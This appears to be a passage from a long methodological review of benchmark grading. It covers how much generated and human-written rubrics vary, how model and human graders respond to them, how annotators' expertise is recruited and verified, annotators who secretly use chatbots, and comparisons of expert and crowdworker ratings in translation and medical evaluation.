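Repeated grading is still worth doing because an average of 0.02 can hide large errors on individual patches. In one task, four patches made the same single effective change, but under the same rubric three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24.

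The same model, given the same instructions each time, wrote all the rubrics in this experiment. Rubrics from two people or two different models might differ more, while rubrics that are drafted, reviewed and corrected, as PaperBench's were, might differ less. The study's ratio of four to one may therefore not hold for benchmarks whose rubrics come from experts.

Making more than one rubric per task is also much easier when the rubrics are generated. The median generated rubric cost about $0.25, so a benchmark could have five for every task. PaperBench's rubrics took several weeks per paper, so a second independent set would take a lot of work even for a few papers.

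Averaging over rubrics removes the variation between them, but not a tendency that all of a writer's rubrics share. Among patches that passed the tests, those that resembled the software project's own fix scored 0.872 on average, and those written differently scored 0.777. One likely reason is that some criteria described a particular solution instead of what any correct solution must do.

### Rubrics written by people and by models

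Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested in *RubricBench* whether models choose the right criteria. Their benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, and the grader has to pick the one people preferred in each pair. They selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone.

Two annotators independently drafted a rubric for each task from the instruction, without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer merged the drafts and kept only the criteria on which they agreed. Seven models then graded the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they had generated, and with the human-written rubric. Results for three of the models are below. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

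| Model grader | No rubric | Generated rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Across the seven models, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human-written rubrics than with generated ones. To check whether the models were just bad at applying their own rubrics, Zhang and colleagues had two annotators judge 100 randomly chosen pairs with each kind of rubric. The annotators were right 92% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61% with rubrics generated by Gemini. Gemini's own accuracy on these pairs fell from 83% to 54%.

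This is good evidence that the generated rubrics were at fault, because people who could pick the better answer with one rubric often failed with the other. The check used only 100 pairs, but the choice of pairs can't explain a drop of 31 points, since the 95% margin of error is about 10 points for the lower figure and 5 for the higher one. With only two graders, it is less certain that others would have done the same. Both graders also judged the pairs under both conditions, so remembering one may have affected their judgments in the other. The pairs were chosen to be difficult, so the drop on ordinary tasks could be smaller.

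Two rubrics can pick different winners from the same pair of answers. In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. One answer asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates a total. The human-written rubric requires the answer to say what information is missing and not guess, so the first answer wins. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so the second wins. Some users might prefer a calculation with a clearly stated assumption, and a rubric writer has to decide whether to allow it.

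Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria directly with the human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion, and the researchers counted these as "hallucinations", although a criterion can be sensible even if the human writers did not think of it. They also did not report how closely the two human drafts matched before merging them, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch is normal variation between writers. The accuracy results are stronger evidence because they do not treat every departure from the human rubric as an error.

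GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it used 32 generated rubrics per task instead of 4. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 75.4% to 85.3% when it had eight human-written criteria instead of two. Generating more rubrics with the same model can reduce random variation, but is unlikely to add a requirement that the model keeps leaving out.

### Graders that barely respond to a new rubric

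A score can also stay the same because the grader makes little use of the rubric. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) looked for this in the grading of mathematical proofs in *QEDBENCH*. They collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 university-level problems. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted two rubrics for each problem, and human experts revised them.

The expert rubric grades a proof on whether it is logically sound and lets the writer skip steps that a specialist would find obvious. The course-specific rubric follows the standards of an undergraduate course and takes points off for using an advanced theorem without deriving it. A short proof that relies on such a theorem could therefore score well under the expert rubric and badly under the course-specific one.

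Human experts graded the proofs with only the expert rubric, while seven model graders used both that rubric and a course-specific one. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores had a correlation with the human scores of 0.69 with the expert rubric and 0.67 with the course-specific one, and differed from them by an average of 0.13 and 0.14, respectively. Scores fell a little with the stricter rubric. For example, the model graders' average score for proofs by Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 0.957 to 0.926.

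Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the model's own standard for a correct proof largely overrides the rubric. That may be right, but the experiment cannot show how much the scores should have changed, because no person graded the proofs with the course-specific rubric. If few of the proofs used advanced theorems, a careful human grader would also have given similar scores with both rubrics.

The rubrics may also have been too alike. For one problem, about the existence of a path through a graph, both rubrics give full marks for essentially the same proof by induction, so a proof of that kind should get the same score under either. A better test would use proofs that break one rubric's rules but not the other's, with human grades under both rubrics.

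The format of the rubric may also matter. In the study of code patches, a new rubric changed a patch's score by about 0.11 on average, so GPT-5.4 evidently responded to the criteria. It had to give a verdict on each criterion, whereas the proof graders gave one overall score on a six-level scale, which leaves more room for a general impression. The two studies differ in too many other ways to establish whether the format is the reason.

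### One name, several meanings

Results can also be hard to compare across papers, because two papers may use the same name for different criteria. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 165 papers in which people evaluated computer-generated text, and found more than 200 terms for aspects of quality, used very inconsistently. One team's "fluency" might mean correct grammar and another's might mean ease of reading, so high fluency scores in two papers may not measure the same quality.

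Later work has tried to standardize the definitions. *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) draws on three surveys of published evaluations to compile a set of named and defined criteria, arranged from general to specific. Researchers can map their own criteria to the set and see whether two papers measured the same thing.

Rubrics written for a single task avoid some of this confusion. The criterion "Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding" leaves less room for interpretation than "accuracy". The confusion returns when a paper groups such criteria and reports an average for "accuracy" or "completeness", because another paper may have grouped similar criteria differently.

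Measures of the graders themselves have the same problem. Three of the 2026 papers describe graders or scores as lenient, and each means something else:

| Paper | What "lenient" or "leniency" refers to | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | How far the model grader's average score is above the human average | 6.4 percentage points |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | The share of proofs failed by human experts that a model grader passes | 38.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro |
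| Gerek and colleagues | The share of patches failing the tests that score at least as high as the average passing patch | 17.9% |

These figures do not show that one grader is more lenient than another. A grader with a high rate on the second measure could still have an average score close to the human average if it also failed many good proofs.

### Stable rankings and changing scores

None of this means that graders would do better without rubrics, because a shared rubric at least has everyone judging the same things.

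*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) compared holistic and rubric scoring on 16 models' replies to 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. Three model graders from different companies scored the replies both ways. In holistic scoring, the grader read a checklist for guidance but gave a single score from 1 to 10. In rubric scoring, it gave a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion.

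They also tested a filtered version of the rubrics, which left out 4,512 of the 12,920 criteria. The filters removed criteria that every model passed or every model failed, criteria whose verdicts changed when the same grader repeated its work, and criteria that the two best models failed and the worst passed.

| | Holistic | Rubric, unfiltered | Rubric, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the same rank from both graders, in the pair that disagreed most | 7 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
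| Average gap between neighboring models, in points | 2.24 | 2.22 | 3.26 |
| Gap between first and last, in points | 33.5 | 33.3 | 48.9 |

With holistic scoring, the graders disagreed on the best model. Gemini 3 Flash ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, and the other two ranked GPT-5.2 first. With filtered rubrics, all three graders ranked the models in the same order.

The improvement from 7 to 14 is more convincing than the later perfect agreement because it came before any filtering. The filters relied on verdicts from the same three graders on the same 16 models, so selection partly explains the perfect agreement. Removing criteria that the best models fail and the worst model passes also tends to preserve the existing ranking. New models, or graders that had no part in the filtering, would be a fairer test.

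Malaquias Junior and colleagues present the wider gaps as a gain in the benchmark's ability to distinguish between models. Much of the increase may come simply from dividing by fewer criteria. Suppose one model meets 8 of 10 criteria, another meets 6, and every model meets the same 3. The two models score 80% and 60%. Without those 3 criteria, they score 5/7 and 3/7, or 71% and 43%, so the gap grows from 20 points to 29 although neither model's answers have changed. Removing 4,512 criteria cut the total from 12,920 to 8,408. If each removed criterion had been passed by every model or failed by every model, the gaps would have grown by 12,920 / 8,408 − 1, or 54%. They actually grew by 47%.

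The example also shows how scores can change a great deal while the ranking stays the same, because a stricter rubric may lower every model's score by a similar amount. A stable ranking is enough for choosing between two models, but not for claiming that a model earns 80% of the credit or is good enough to use.

The way criteria are combined into a score can have the same effect. Patel and colleagues calculated two scores from the same verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met an average of 88.4% of the criteria per question, but met all of them on only 49.6% of questions. The three main models ranked in the same order on both measures, but the gap between first and third was 6.8 points on the first measure and 17.6 on the second.

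Even when graders agree on a ranking, a new rubric could still change it. Patel and colleagues also had three model graders score the three main models, and all three graders produced the same ranking. But they shared one set of rubrics, as did the graders in the Portuguese study. In that study, GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria and was also one of the 16 models being ranked. For each conversation, it worked from three examples, one of which was its own reply. If the criteria favored its style of answer, all three graders could have favored it too.

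The repeated rubrics for code patches offer some indirect evidence. Gerek and colleagues calculated how often a patch that passed the tests scored higher than one that failed, within the same task. The three sets of rubrics gave averages of 0.842, 0.842 and 0.818, so the average barely changed even though individual scores did. Results for particular tasks were less consistent, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.74 between sets.

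Average scores change less than individual task scores because the changes partly cancel out across tasks. If a new rubric changes each task's score with a standard deviation of 0.08, independently of the others, the average over 100 tasks changes with a standard deviation of 0.08 / √100, or 0.008. In that case, new rubrics could easily reverse a lead of one percentage point but would be very unlikely to reverse a lead of five. A bias toward one model's style across many tasks could reverse a larger lead because its effects would not cancel out.

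Absolute scores are harder to interpret than rankings. Gerek and colleagues also used their rubrics to score the fixes that the software projects had adopted. These averaged 0.814, and 47 of the 500 scored below 0.5. A patch that scores 0.8 on these rubrics therefore does about as well as the average accepted fix.

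## How annotators are recruited and their expertise checked

Extra rubrics and repeated grading don't help when annotators lack the knowledge an item requires, such as the danger of taking naproxen with warfarin. A benchmark team has to recruit people who know the subject and check their expertise.

Claimed expertise is what annotators report about themselves, for example by ticking "pharmacist" on a form. It becomes verified when the team confirms it with outside evidence, such as a public register of pharmacists. Demonstrated expertise is good performance on the task itself, such as recognizing that a sample answer is wrong to recommend naproxen. A pharmacist whose knowledge is 20 years out of date could pass the register check but misjudge the sample answer.

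### Where annotators come from

Some benchmark teams annotate the data themselves or have colleagues do it. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that handle ride-hailing requests, was annotated by interns and employees whose jobs already included labeling data. Other teams recruit on a crowdwork platform such as Prolific, where people sign up for small paid tasks, or hire a company that employs annotators.

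AI companies often recruit specialists through firms such as Mercor, which supply doctors, lawyers and engineers to teach and grade models. The advertised rate for attorneys is $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature about people who train AI to do their jobs.

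One of them, a former journalist and content marketer who goes by the pseudonym Katya, described how Mercor hired her. An AI interviewer called Melvin asked her specific questions about her CV over her webcam. The job offer required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who were inventing questions that users might ask a chatbot, writing an ideal answer to each, and listing in detail what made the answer ideal. Other workers then reviewed the results.

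Katya's work was for training a model, and nobody told her whose model it was. But a graded benchmark also consists of tasks, reference answers and rubrics, so the same workforce can supply both training data and benchmarks.

High pay attracts real experts but also gives other people a reason to overstate their qualifications. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, people who do this work on top of full-time jobs, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Many are probably as qualified as they claim, but even a qualified person may grade badly when starting a second shift late in the evening.

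Recruiters can be under pressure too, and a contractor paid to fill places quickly has little reason to question a doubtful CV. People who had worked on Google's Gemini model told The Christian Science Monitor that recruiters had misled them. The recruiters worked for some 90 outside contractors, many of which were competing for business from GlobalLogic, the firm that managed Gemini's raters.

### Eight ways to check

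The table lists the usual checks, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it establishes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | What the annotator claims | The annotator exaggerates or lies |
| Platform filter | That an account has a certain attribute or work history | The attribute is self-reported, or someone else uses the account |
| Degree or publications | Past study or research in a field | The CV is false, or the field is not the one the item needs |
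| Licence and identity check | That a named person may practice, and that the applicant is that person | The licence holder passes the check and someone else does the work |
| Interview | That the applicant can discuss the work live | The applicant reads out a chatbot's answers or uses a fake video image |
| Qualification test | That the applicant could answer those questions that day | Answers leak, or the applicant gets help |
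| Gold questions | Accuracy on items with known answers, during the work | Annotators recognize the items, or the items are too easy |
| Continued review | That another person found the work acceptable | The reviewer shares the annotator's mistake |

The order depends on how well the team carries out each check. An unsupervised online quiz may be weaker evidence of expertise than a licence check, because an annotator can use a chatbot to answer it. The checks also support each other, since a test measures what a person knows and an identity check confirms who took it.

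### Checks on the person

A platform filter might limit a task to accounts with a certain first language, profession or record of accepted work. Account holders often report the first two themselves in a questionnaire, so filtering on them may be little better than asking annotators directly. A good work record is better evidence, but only of reliability on the tasks the person did before.

Teams that recruit annotators on online platforms often add attention checks, such as an item that tells the annotator to choose the second option. *MSI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, recruited graders on Prolific and excluded two submissions that failed such checks. Attention checks catch people who aren't reading, but a careful reader who lacks medical knowledge, for example, can still pass them. That may not matter much for this benchmark, since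 most people can judge whether an assistant responded sensibly in a group conversation.

Anyone who has an annotator's name can easily confirm their degrees and publications. A licence is usually better evidence of current competence, because a regulator can suspend it. To check a pharmacist's licence properly, for example, the team needs to find the name in the register and match the applicant to an identity document. Without the second step, an applicant can use a real pharmacist's name. A pharmacist who passes both checks could later sell the account or give the work to someone cheaper, and the team would need to repeat the identity check during the work to notice.

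An interview lets the team ask follow-up questions that a prepared script doesn't cover. Katya's interview drew on her CV. Questions about a CV test whether an applicant's account of their career is consistent, but they are a weaker test of whether the applicant can tell good advertising copy from bad.

Video interviews have also become easier to fake. Hoffman (2026), in *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors*, reported that investors' demand for people who know about AI has drawn impostors to expert networks, the firms that put investors in touch with specialists. The networks have responded with extra screening, identity checks and questions designed to trip up AI avatars. This case concerns advice to investors, not data labeling or benchmarks, but a labeling firm that interviews applicants by video could be deceived in the same way.

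### Checks on the work

*D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language benchmark of everyday moral dilemmas, had one of the stricter qualification tests for annotators. It required applicants to have a master's degree and reviewed their documents. Applicants then had to score at least 85 out of 100 on a closed-book test and label 50 trial items with a kappa above 0.75 against a gold standard.

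Fifty items is still a short test. Suppose each item needs a yes-or-no label, and the correct label is yes for half of them. A kappa above 0.75 then requires at least 44 correct labels. An annotator whose long-run kappa is only 0.65 would get 82.5% of labels right on average and have about a 20% chance of passing, so if many such people apply, some will pass.

The trial also measures agreement with the team's own answers. For a question about a drug interaction, that is close to measuring correctness. But in one of the benchmark's dilemmas, a pesticide dealer has to decide whether to give up the trade that has supported the family for three generations, and an applicant who disagrees with the team may have thought about it just as carefully.

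Many teams use a pilot round in place of a formal test. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a study of model graders, needed human labels on research reports and coding work. The researchers considered four professional annotation teams for the reports and five for the coding. They discussed the pilot errors with the teams they chose and clarified the guidelines before the final round. The pilot errors reflect what the annotators knew unaided. The discussion probably improved the later labels, but a good score after it may only mean that the annotators had learned the study's rules.

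A gold question is an item with a known answer, placed among the others so that the annotator can't tell which it is. Unlike an entrance test, it measures performance on an ordinary working day and tests whoever is actually using the account. The main limitation is the number of gold questions needed to separate good graders from weak ones, for example when a good grader is right on 95% of items, a weak one is right on 70%, and the team dismisses anyone who gets less than 80% of the gold questions right.

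| Gold questions | Needed to pass | Chance that the good grader passes | Chance that the weak grader passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 98.8% | 38.3% |
| 50 | 40 | Over 99.9% | 7.9% |

Screening with 10 gold questions would leave more than a third of weak graders in the pool. Using 50 would remove most of them, but is practical only when items are quick to grade. In GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, each comparison took over an hour on average, so 50 gold comparisons would take each grader more than a working week.

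Gold questions also test graders' knowledge only of the topics they cover. If every bad answer among them recommends ibuprofen, a grader who is wrong about naproxen can still get full marks. If the answer key is wrong, the team will dismiss graders who answered correctly.

Continued review can catch problems that no answer key covers. Every GDPval task had at least three human reviews, and the average was five. Reviewers need the same expertise as the annotator and enough time to use it. They may also read a task less carefully if they know that two colleagues have already approved it.

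### Matching the annotator to the item

An expertise check can confirm qualifications that have little to do with the item being judged. A dermatologist with a valid licence and 20 years in practice is a medical expert, but a newly qualified pharmacist would probably judge an answer about warfarin better.

Patwardhan and colleagues matched GDPval's graders to tasks by occupation. This prevents an accountant from grading a nurse's work, but one occupation can include people with different expertise, such as tax lawyers and criminal lawyers. The three annotators for *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* had training in grading business-school cases, but they may not have known every business discipline equally well.

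Some items need less expertise than their subject suggests. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) compares models with annotators from a professional annotation company. The annotators had a bachelor's degree and at least two years of annotation experience, and one had studied human resource management. Two of the six datasets were medical, but the researchers argue that these needed no medical training because the annotators only had to recognize explicit patterns in the text and apply set categories.

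The agreement figures are not enough to confirm or refute this. At least four annotators chose the same label for 80.1% of items in one medical dataset and 61.1% in the other, where 5.0% of items had no leading label, the highest share of the six datasets. But agreement by the same four-annotator measure was even lower in a non-medical dataset, at 44.8%, so a lack of medical knowledge may not be the cause. Asking doctors to label a sample of the same items would test this directly.

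Two annotation jobs in the same paper can also require different levels of expertise. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that scores research reports on how much of a topic they cover, and "ten PhD-level annotators" checked the scoring. In one job, they decided whether reports contained particular facts, such as that the 1980 game *Rogue* is the source of the name "roguelike". The instructions told them to judge only what was in the report, so careful reading was enough. Kappa between the first two annotators was 0.841.

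In the second job, three people from a pool of ten rated each report's breadth, depth and overall quality from 1 to 10. A rater needs to know the subject to notice what a report has left out. The reports covered 12 cases, each from a different domain. Huang and colleagues call these ratings "expert assessments" but do not give the annotators' fields. The high kappa on the first job is no evidence that the annotators were good at the second.

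Letting raters skip items outside their expertise is a simple protection against unqualified ratings. In December 2024, news outlets reported that Google had largely withdrawn this option from the contract workers who rated Gemini's answers. Under the earlier guidelines, raters were supposed to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or math. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, under the new guidelines they were not supposed to skip prompts that needed specialist knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they did not know the field.

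Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports that contractors could still skip an item only if it was missing text, such as the prompt or response, or contained harmful content that required a special consent form. It also reports that contractors sometimes had to review highly technical answers about rare diseases. One contractor objected that skipping had been meant to pass the item to someone better qualified.

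Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. It added that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson said the change would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were scoring only the parts they understood.

That is a fair answer for formatting, which a rater can judge without knowing any cardiology. For accuracy, the change did little harm if Google set aside ratings from people who noted that they did not know the field. Including those ratings in the average would have made it less reliable.

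These were product ratings, but benchmarks also measure how well a system works, so a benchmark team that forced graders to score every item would have the same problem. It could instead accept "cannot judge" as an answer and send the item to another grader.

### What an outsider could confirm

Readers of a benchmark paper usually have to trust its description of the annotators. A later section covers how often papers include such a description, but a few examples show how much the descriptions differ.

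The people who created GDPval's tasks needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and a résumé with a record of recognition, promotion and management. They then had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. On average, they had 14 years' experience.

An outsider can't confirm a particular expert's background. Patwardhan and colleagues list some of the experts' past employers, including Goldman Sachs, Boeing and Kmart, but not what the experts did there. The experts average 14 years of experience, but that figure could differ widely between occupations. However, the team published 220 tasks, so someone who works in one of the 44 occupations can read its tasks and judge whether they resemble real work. That judgment is indirect evidence about the expertise of the people who wrote them.

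Patwardhan and colleagues describe the graders as "additional occupational experts" but do not specify in the main text whether these experts passed the same interview, background check and quiz. This matters because the headline results are the graders' preferences.

The team removed model names from the filenames to keep the grading blind, but acknowledges that graders may still have recognized some models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader with a strong opinion about AI, or about one company, could have let it affect their grades. Asking graders to guess where each output came from would show how well the blinding worked.

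Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LMR-BENCH*, give more specific academic conditions. Their benchmark tests whether AI agents can rewrite missing functions in the code of language-modeling papers. An appendix describes a panel of 30 specialists, each of whom met at least two of these conditions:

- A PhD, or several peer-reviewed publications in a relevant discipline
- At least two first-author papers in leading conferences or journals within the past five years
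- Service as a reviewer for one of those venues, or comparable research standing

Anyone with the specialists' names could check most of this, because theses and papers are public and conferences often list their reviewers, but the appendix does not name them. Other parts of the paper also don't match the appendix. The data collection section describes 12 researchers who were both co-authors and annotators, while the discussion of results mentions four human annotators. In the ethics statement, Yan and colleagues write that co-authors carried out all human annotation and evaluation. The paper has 14 authors, so the 30 specialists cannot all be among them.

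The numbers may refer to different stages of the work, but then the ethics statement would be wrong about who did it. If the statement is right, the annotators are named on the paper and readers can look them up, but they also had a stake in the benchmark they were judging.

The conditions establish research standing, but not skill at finding errors in code. Yan and colleagues observed that human graders often marked unfamiliar but plausible solutions as logically correct even when the output was wrong. Each evaluation took about ten minutes, and an experienced researcher could easily miss a bug in that time, especially in a method they had never used.

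Other papers give much less to check.

| Paper | Description of the annotators | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Ten "PhD-level annotators" | Their fields, how the team found them, and whether they have doctorates |
| *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark on gaps in research proposals | Two "graduate-level annotators" with backgrounds in computer science and machine learning | Whether they are students or graduates, and whether they have carried out research like that in the proposals |
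| *RideWay* | University-educated interns and employees aged 18–35 in China and the United States, two-thirds of them female | How well they can judge the task |

"PhD-level" might mean that the annotators have doctorates, that they are studying for them, or that the team thinks they know as much as people with doctorates. The last row gives more detail than the other two, but age and sex don't show how well someone can grade. Those details may be enough for ride-hailing requests, which need no specialist training, but for graders of medical advice they would leave out the most important fact, which is their medical expertise.

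Hao and colleagues' account of *D2VBench* is more informative because it includes pass marks, though outsiders still have to trust that the team applied them. Publishing the test and the number of applicants who failed would let others judge how hard it was.

### Annotators who use AI

All of these checks except continued review and gold questions happen before the work begins, so a real expert can pass them and then use a chatbot to do the work.

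For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models through other companies. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one showed Cox what they said was their own termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Another said that in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

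Annotators who use chatbots for their work are difficult to catch. Reviewers were instructed in an internal document not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and to look at the overall pattern of someone's work instead of any single clue. The signs included repetitive wording, certain punctuation habits and very fast work. Reviewers were also not to tell annotators why they were suspected, since that would help them hide their chatbot use. Reviewers who judge by style will miss annotators who edit the chatbot's text, and may accuse people who simply write that way.

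These are contractors' accounts, and none includes a measured rate of AI use. Dismissals would not show the rate, because they count only the people who were caught. The contractors were helping to train and improve ChatGPT, not building a benchmark, but benchmark annotators hired through the same companies have a similar opportunity and motive to use AI. A benchmark usually needs fewer annotators, which makes supervision easier, but its items can take an hour each, so a chatbot saves the annotator more time.

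Undisclosed AI use by annotators would be especially harmful when a team is checking a model grader against people, because the team could end up partly comparing the model with itself. Suppose the model agrees with unaided human graders on 80% of verdicts. If a quarter of the "human" verdicts came from the same model and always matched it, measured agreement would rise to 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 100%, or 85%.

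Requiring a written reason for each verdict is less of a safeguard than it used to be, because a chatbot can produce one in seconds. GDPval's graders gave detailed justifications and LMR-Bench's gave brief ones. Such notes still help a team understand disagreements.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. In a benchmark based on comparisons, this would move results toward 50%. Suppose a model's work beats human work in 40% of honest comparisons. If a tenth of the ratings were random, the measured rate would be 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 50%, or 41%. If a tenth were deliberately reversed, it would be 42%. A few such annotators would have a small effect on a large benchmark, but one among three graders could decide the result of a single task.

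### Testing whether people understand their own work

Scientific journals have a similar problem, since a chatbot can write a paper that its supposed author doesn't understand. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) proposes a supervised exam in which authors answer questions about their own manuscript. The exam is meant to measure their "capacity to verify", the knowledge and reasoning needed to assess their own contribution critically. An author can have this capacity and still not have checked the paper.

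In their prototype, GPT-5.6 Sol writes eight questions based on the manuscript and the author's stated contribution, two of each type in the table below. The last column shows how a benchmark team might adapt them for the pharmacist who wrote the warfarin rubric.

| Type of question | What the author has to do | Possible version for a rubric writer |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Pick the accurate version of a specific claim in the paper | Which of these four criteria is the one you wrote? |
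| Unstated rationale | Explain a choice that the paper does not justify | Why is the warning about bleeding worth 5 points and the list of symptoms only 2? |
| Background knowledge | Define a concept that the paper takes for granted, and explain why it matters | How does ibuprofen raise the risk of bleeding in someone on warfarin? |
| Failure mode | Describe a realistic condition in which the method or finding would break down | What answer would meet all three criteria and still endanger the patient? |

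Payan and colleagues tested the prototype on 31 researchers. Each answered questions about one of their own papers and about an unfamiliar one, with 15 minutes for each set. The scores separated the two kinds of paper with an AUC of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen score for a researcher's own paper would be higher than a randomly chosen score for an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time, counting ties as half.

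This result is promising for detecting people who know nothing about the work they submitted. An annotator who had pasted a chatbot's rubric into a form without reading it would be in much the same position as a researcher questioned about a stranger's paper, but one who had studied the rubric first would be harder to catch. Payan and colleagues warn that an expert may answer correctly about a paper they did not write, and that a real author may struggle with questions outside their part of the work. They advise against treating a poor result as proof of misconduct.

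The exam would be less suitable for checking general expertise. The study found no statistically significant difference between participants' scores on unfamiliar papers in their own field and on those outside it. With 31 participants, it could have missed a moderate difference, but a test meant to separate pharmacists from other people should show a clear advantage for those who know the field. A team hiring graders would do better to have candidates grade sample answers from the benchmark under supervision.

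Grading the exam is also difficult. Participants wanted clearer guidance on how much detail to give and more flexible grading of correct answers that differed from the expected one. Some began to doubt their expertise when the system disagreed with them. For a benchmark, this could mean losing good annotators or teaching them to defer to a model.

An annotator can understand a rubric and still be wrong about the medicine. A pharmacist who believed that naproxen was safe to take with warfarin could explain every criterion and weight. Catching the mistake would require a gold question about naproxen or a second pharmacist who knew the combination was unsafe.

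## Whether expert grading gives different and better answers

Hiring and checking experts is worth the cost only if they grade differently from other people, and better. Researchers can easily test for a difference by having both groups grade the same outputs on the same scale, then comparing the scores and rankings. Showing that experts grade better is harder because it requires a standard other than their own opinion, such as a mistake that anyone can confirm once someone points it out.

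### Translators and crowdworkers

An early large comparison comes from machine translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) studied news translations from the 2020 edition of WMT, an annual contest between translation systems. Each language pair had ten entries, including human translations. Crowdworkers and professional translators separately rated the translations, segment by segment, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Another group of professionals marked individual errors, and most major errors counted for 5 points and most minor ones for 1.

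The table shows six of the 20 entries. A high rating is good, but a high error score is bad.

| Entry | Crowdworkers' rating | Professionals' rating | Professionals' error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English: human A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 3.43 (1st) |
| Chinese to English: human B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
| Chinese to English: THUNLP (machine) | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) | 5.34 (7th) |
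| English to German: human A | 5.20 (2nd) | 4.90 (2nd) | 0.91 (2nd) |
| English to German: human paraphrase | 5.04 (5th) | 4.32 (3rd) | 1.41 (3rd) |
| English to German: Tohoku (machine) | 5.11 (3rd) | 3.95 (4th) | 2.02 (4th) |

For Chinese to English, the professionals and crowdworkers ranked the ten entries very differently. Of the 45 possible pairs, the professionals' ratings tied one, and the crowdworkers put 17 of the other 44 in the opposite order. Eleven of those were pairs of machine systems that the professionals rated within 0.14 points of each other, so chance may explain many of these reversals. The other six involved a human translation. The professionals rated both human translations above every machine, while the crowdworkers rated five machines above human B.

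Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers favor literal translations, which are easier to rate. This likely explains why their ratings differ from the professionals'. For the human paraphrase, linguists had reworded an existing German translation as much as they could, which made it less literal. The professionals rated it 0.37 points above the best machine translation system, but the crowdworkers rated it slightly below two of the systems. The crowdworkers gave only one rating per segment, while the professionals gave three, but with 1,418 segments the crowdworkers' averages were still precise enough to reveal a gap of 0.37.

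There is also some evidence that the professionals graded better. Those who only gave ratings produced almost the same ranking as the group that marked errors, which had to point to specific faults that another translator could check.

Professional translators still differed in strictness. For Chinese to English, the strictest gave an average of 6.27 error points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50. Each translator rated all ten entries for the same documents, so their strictness affected every entry alike. If each system had gone to a different translator, a weak system could have ranked first because its translator was lenient.

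### Doctors and laypeople

The contrast was even sharper in a small medical study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), in which five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the kind of questions patients ask. The physicians' ratings differed clearly among the three, with ChatGPT scoring highest on accuracy, completeness and appropriate urgency, and lowest on potential harm. The laypeople rated all three favorably, with little difference between them.

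However, the physicians judged accuracy and harm, while the lay ratings included ease of understanding and trust. Three chatbots can be equally easy to understand and still differ in accuracy, so the laypeople may have been right about what they rated. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. A benchmark of advice for patients could reasonably report both ratings, but should not use the lay ratings to measure accuracy.

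In a closer comparison, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) had three experts rate supportive conversations using the same questions, criteria and scale as crowdworkers. Each expert supplied 1,050 annotations. The researchers argue against treating the experts' ratings as the truth, because the experts reasonably disagreed with each other. They propose instead comparing the crowdworkers' agreement with the median expert rating to the experts' agreement with each other.

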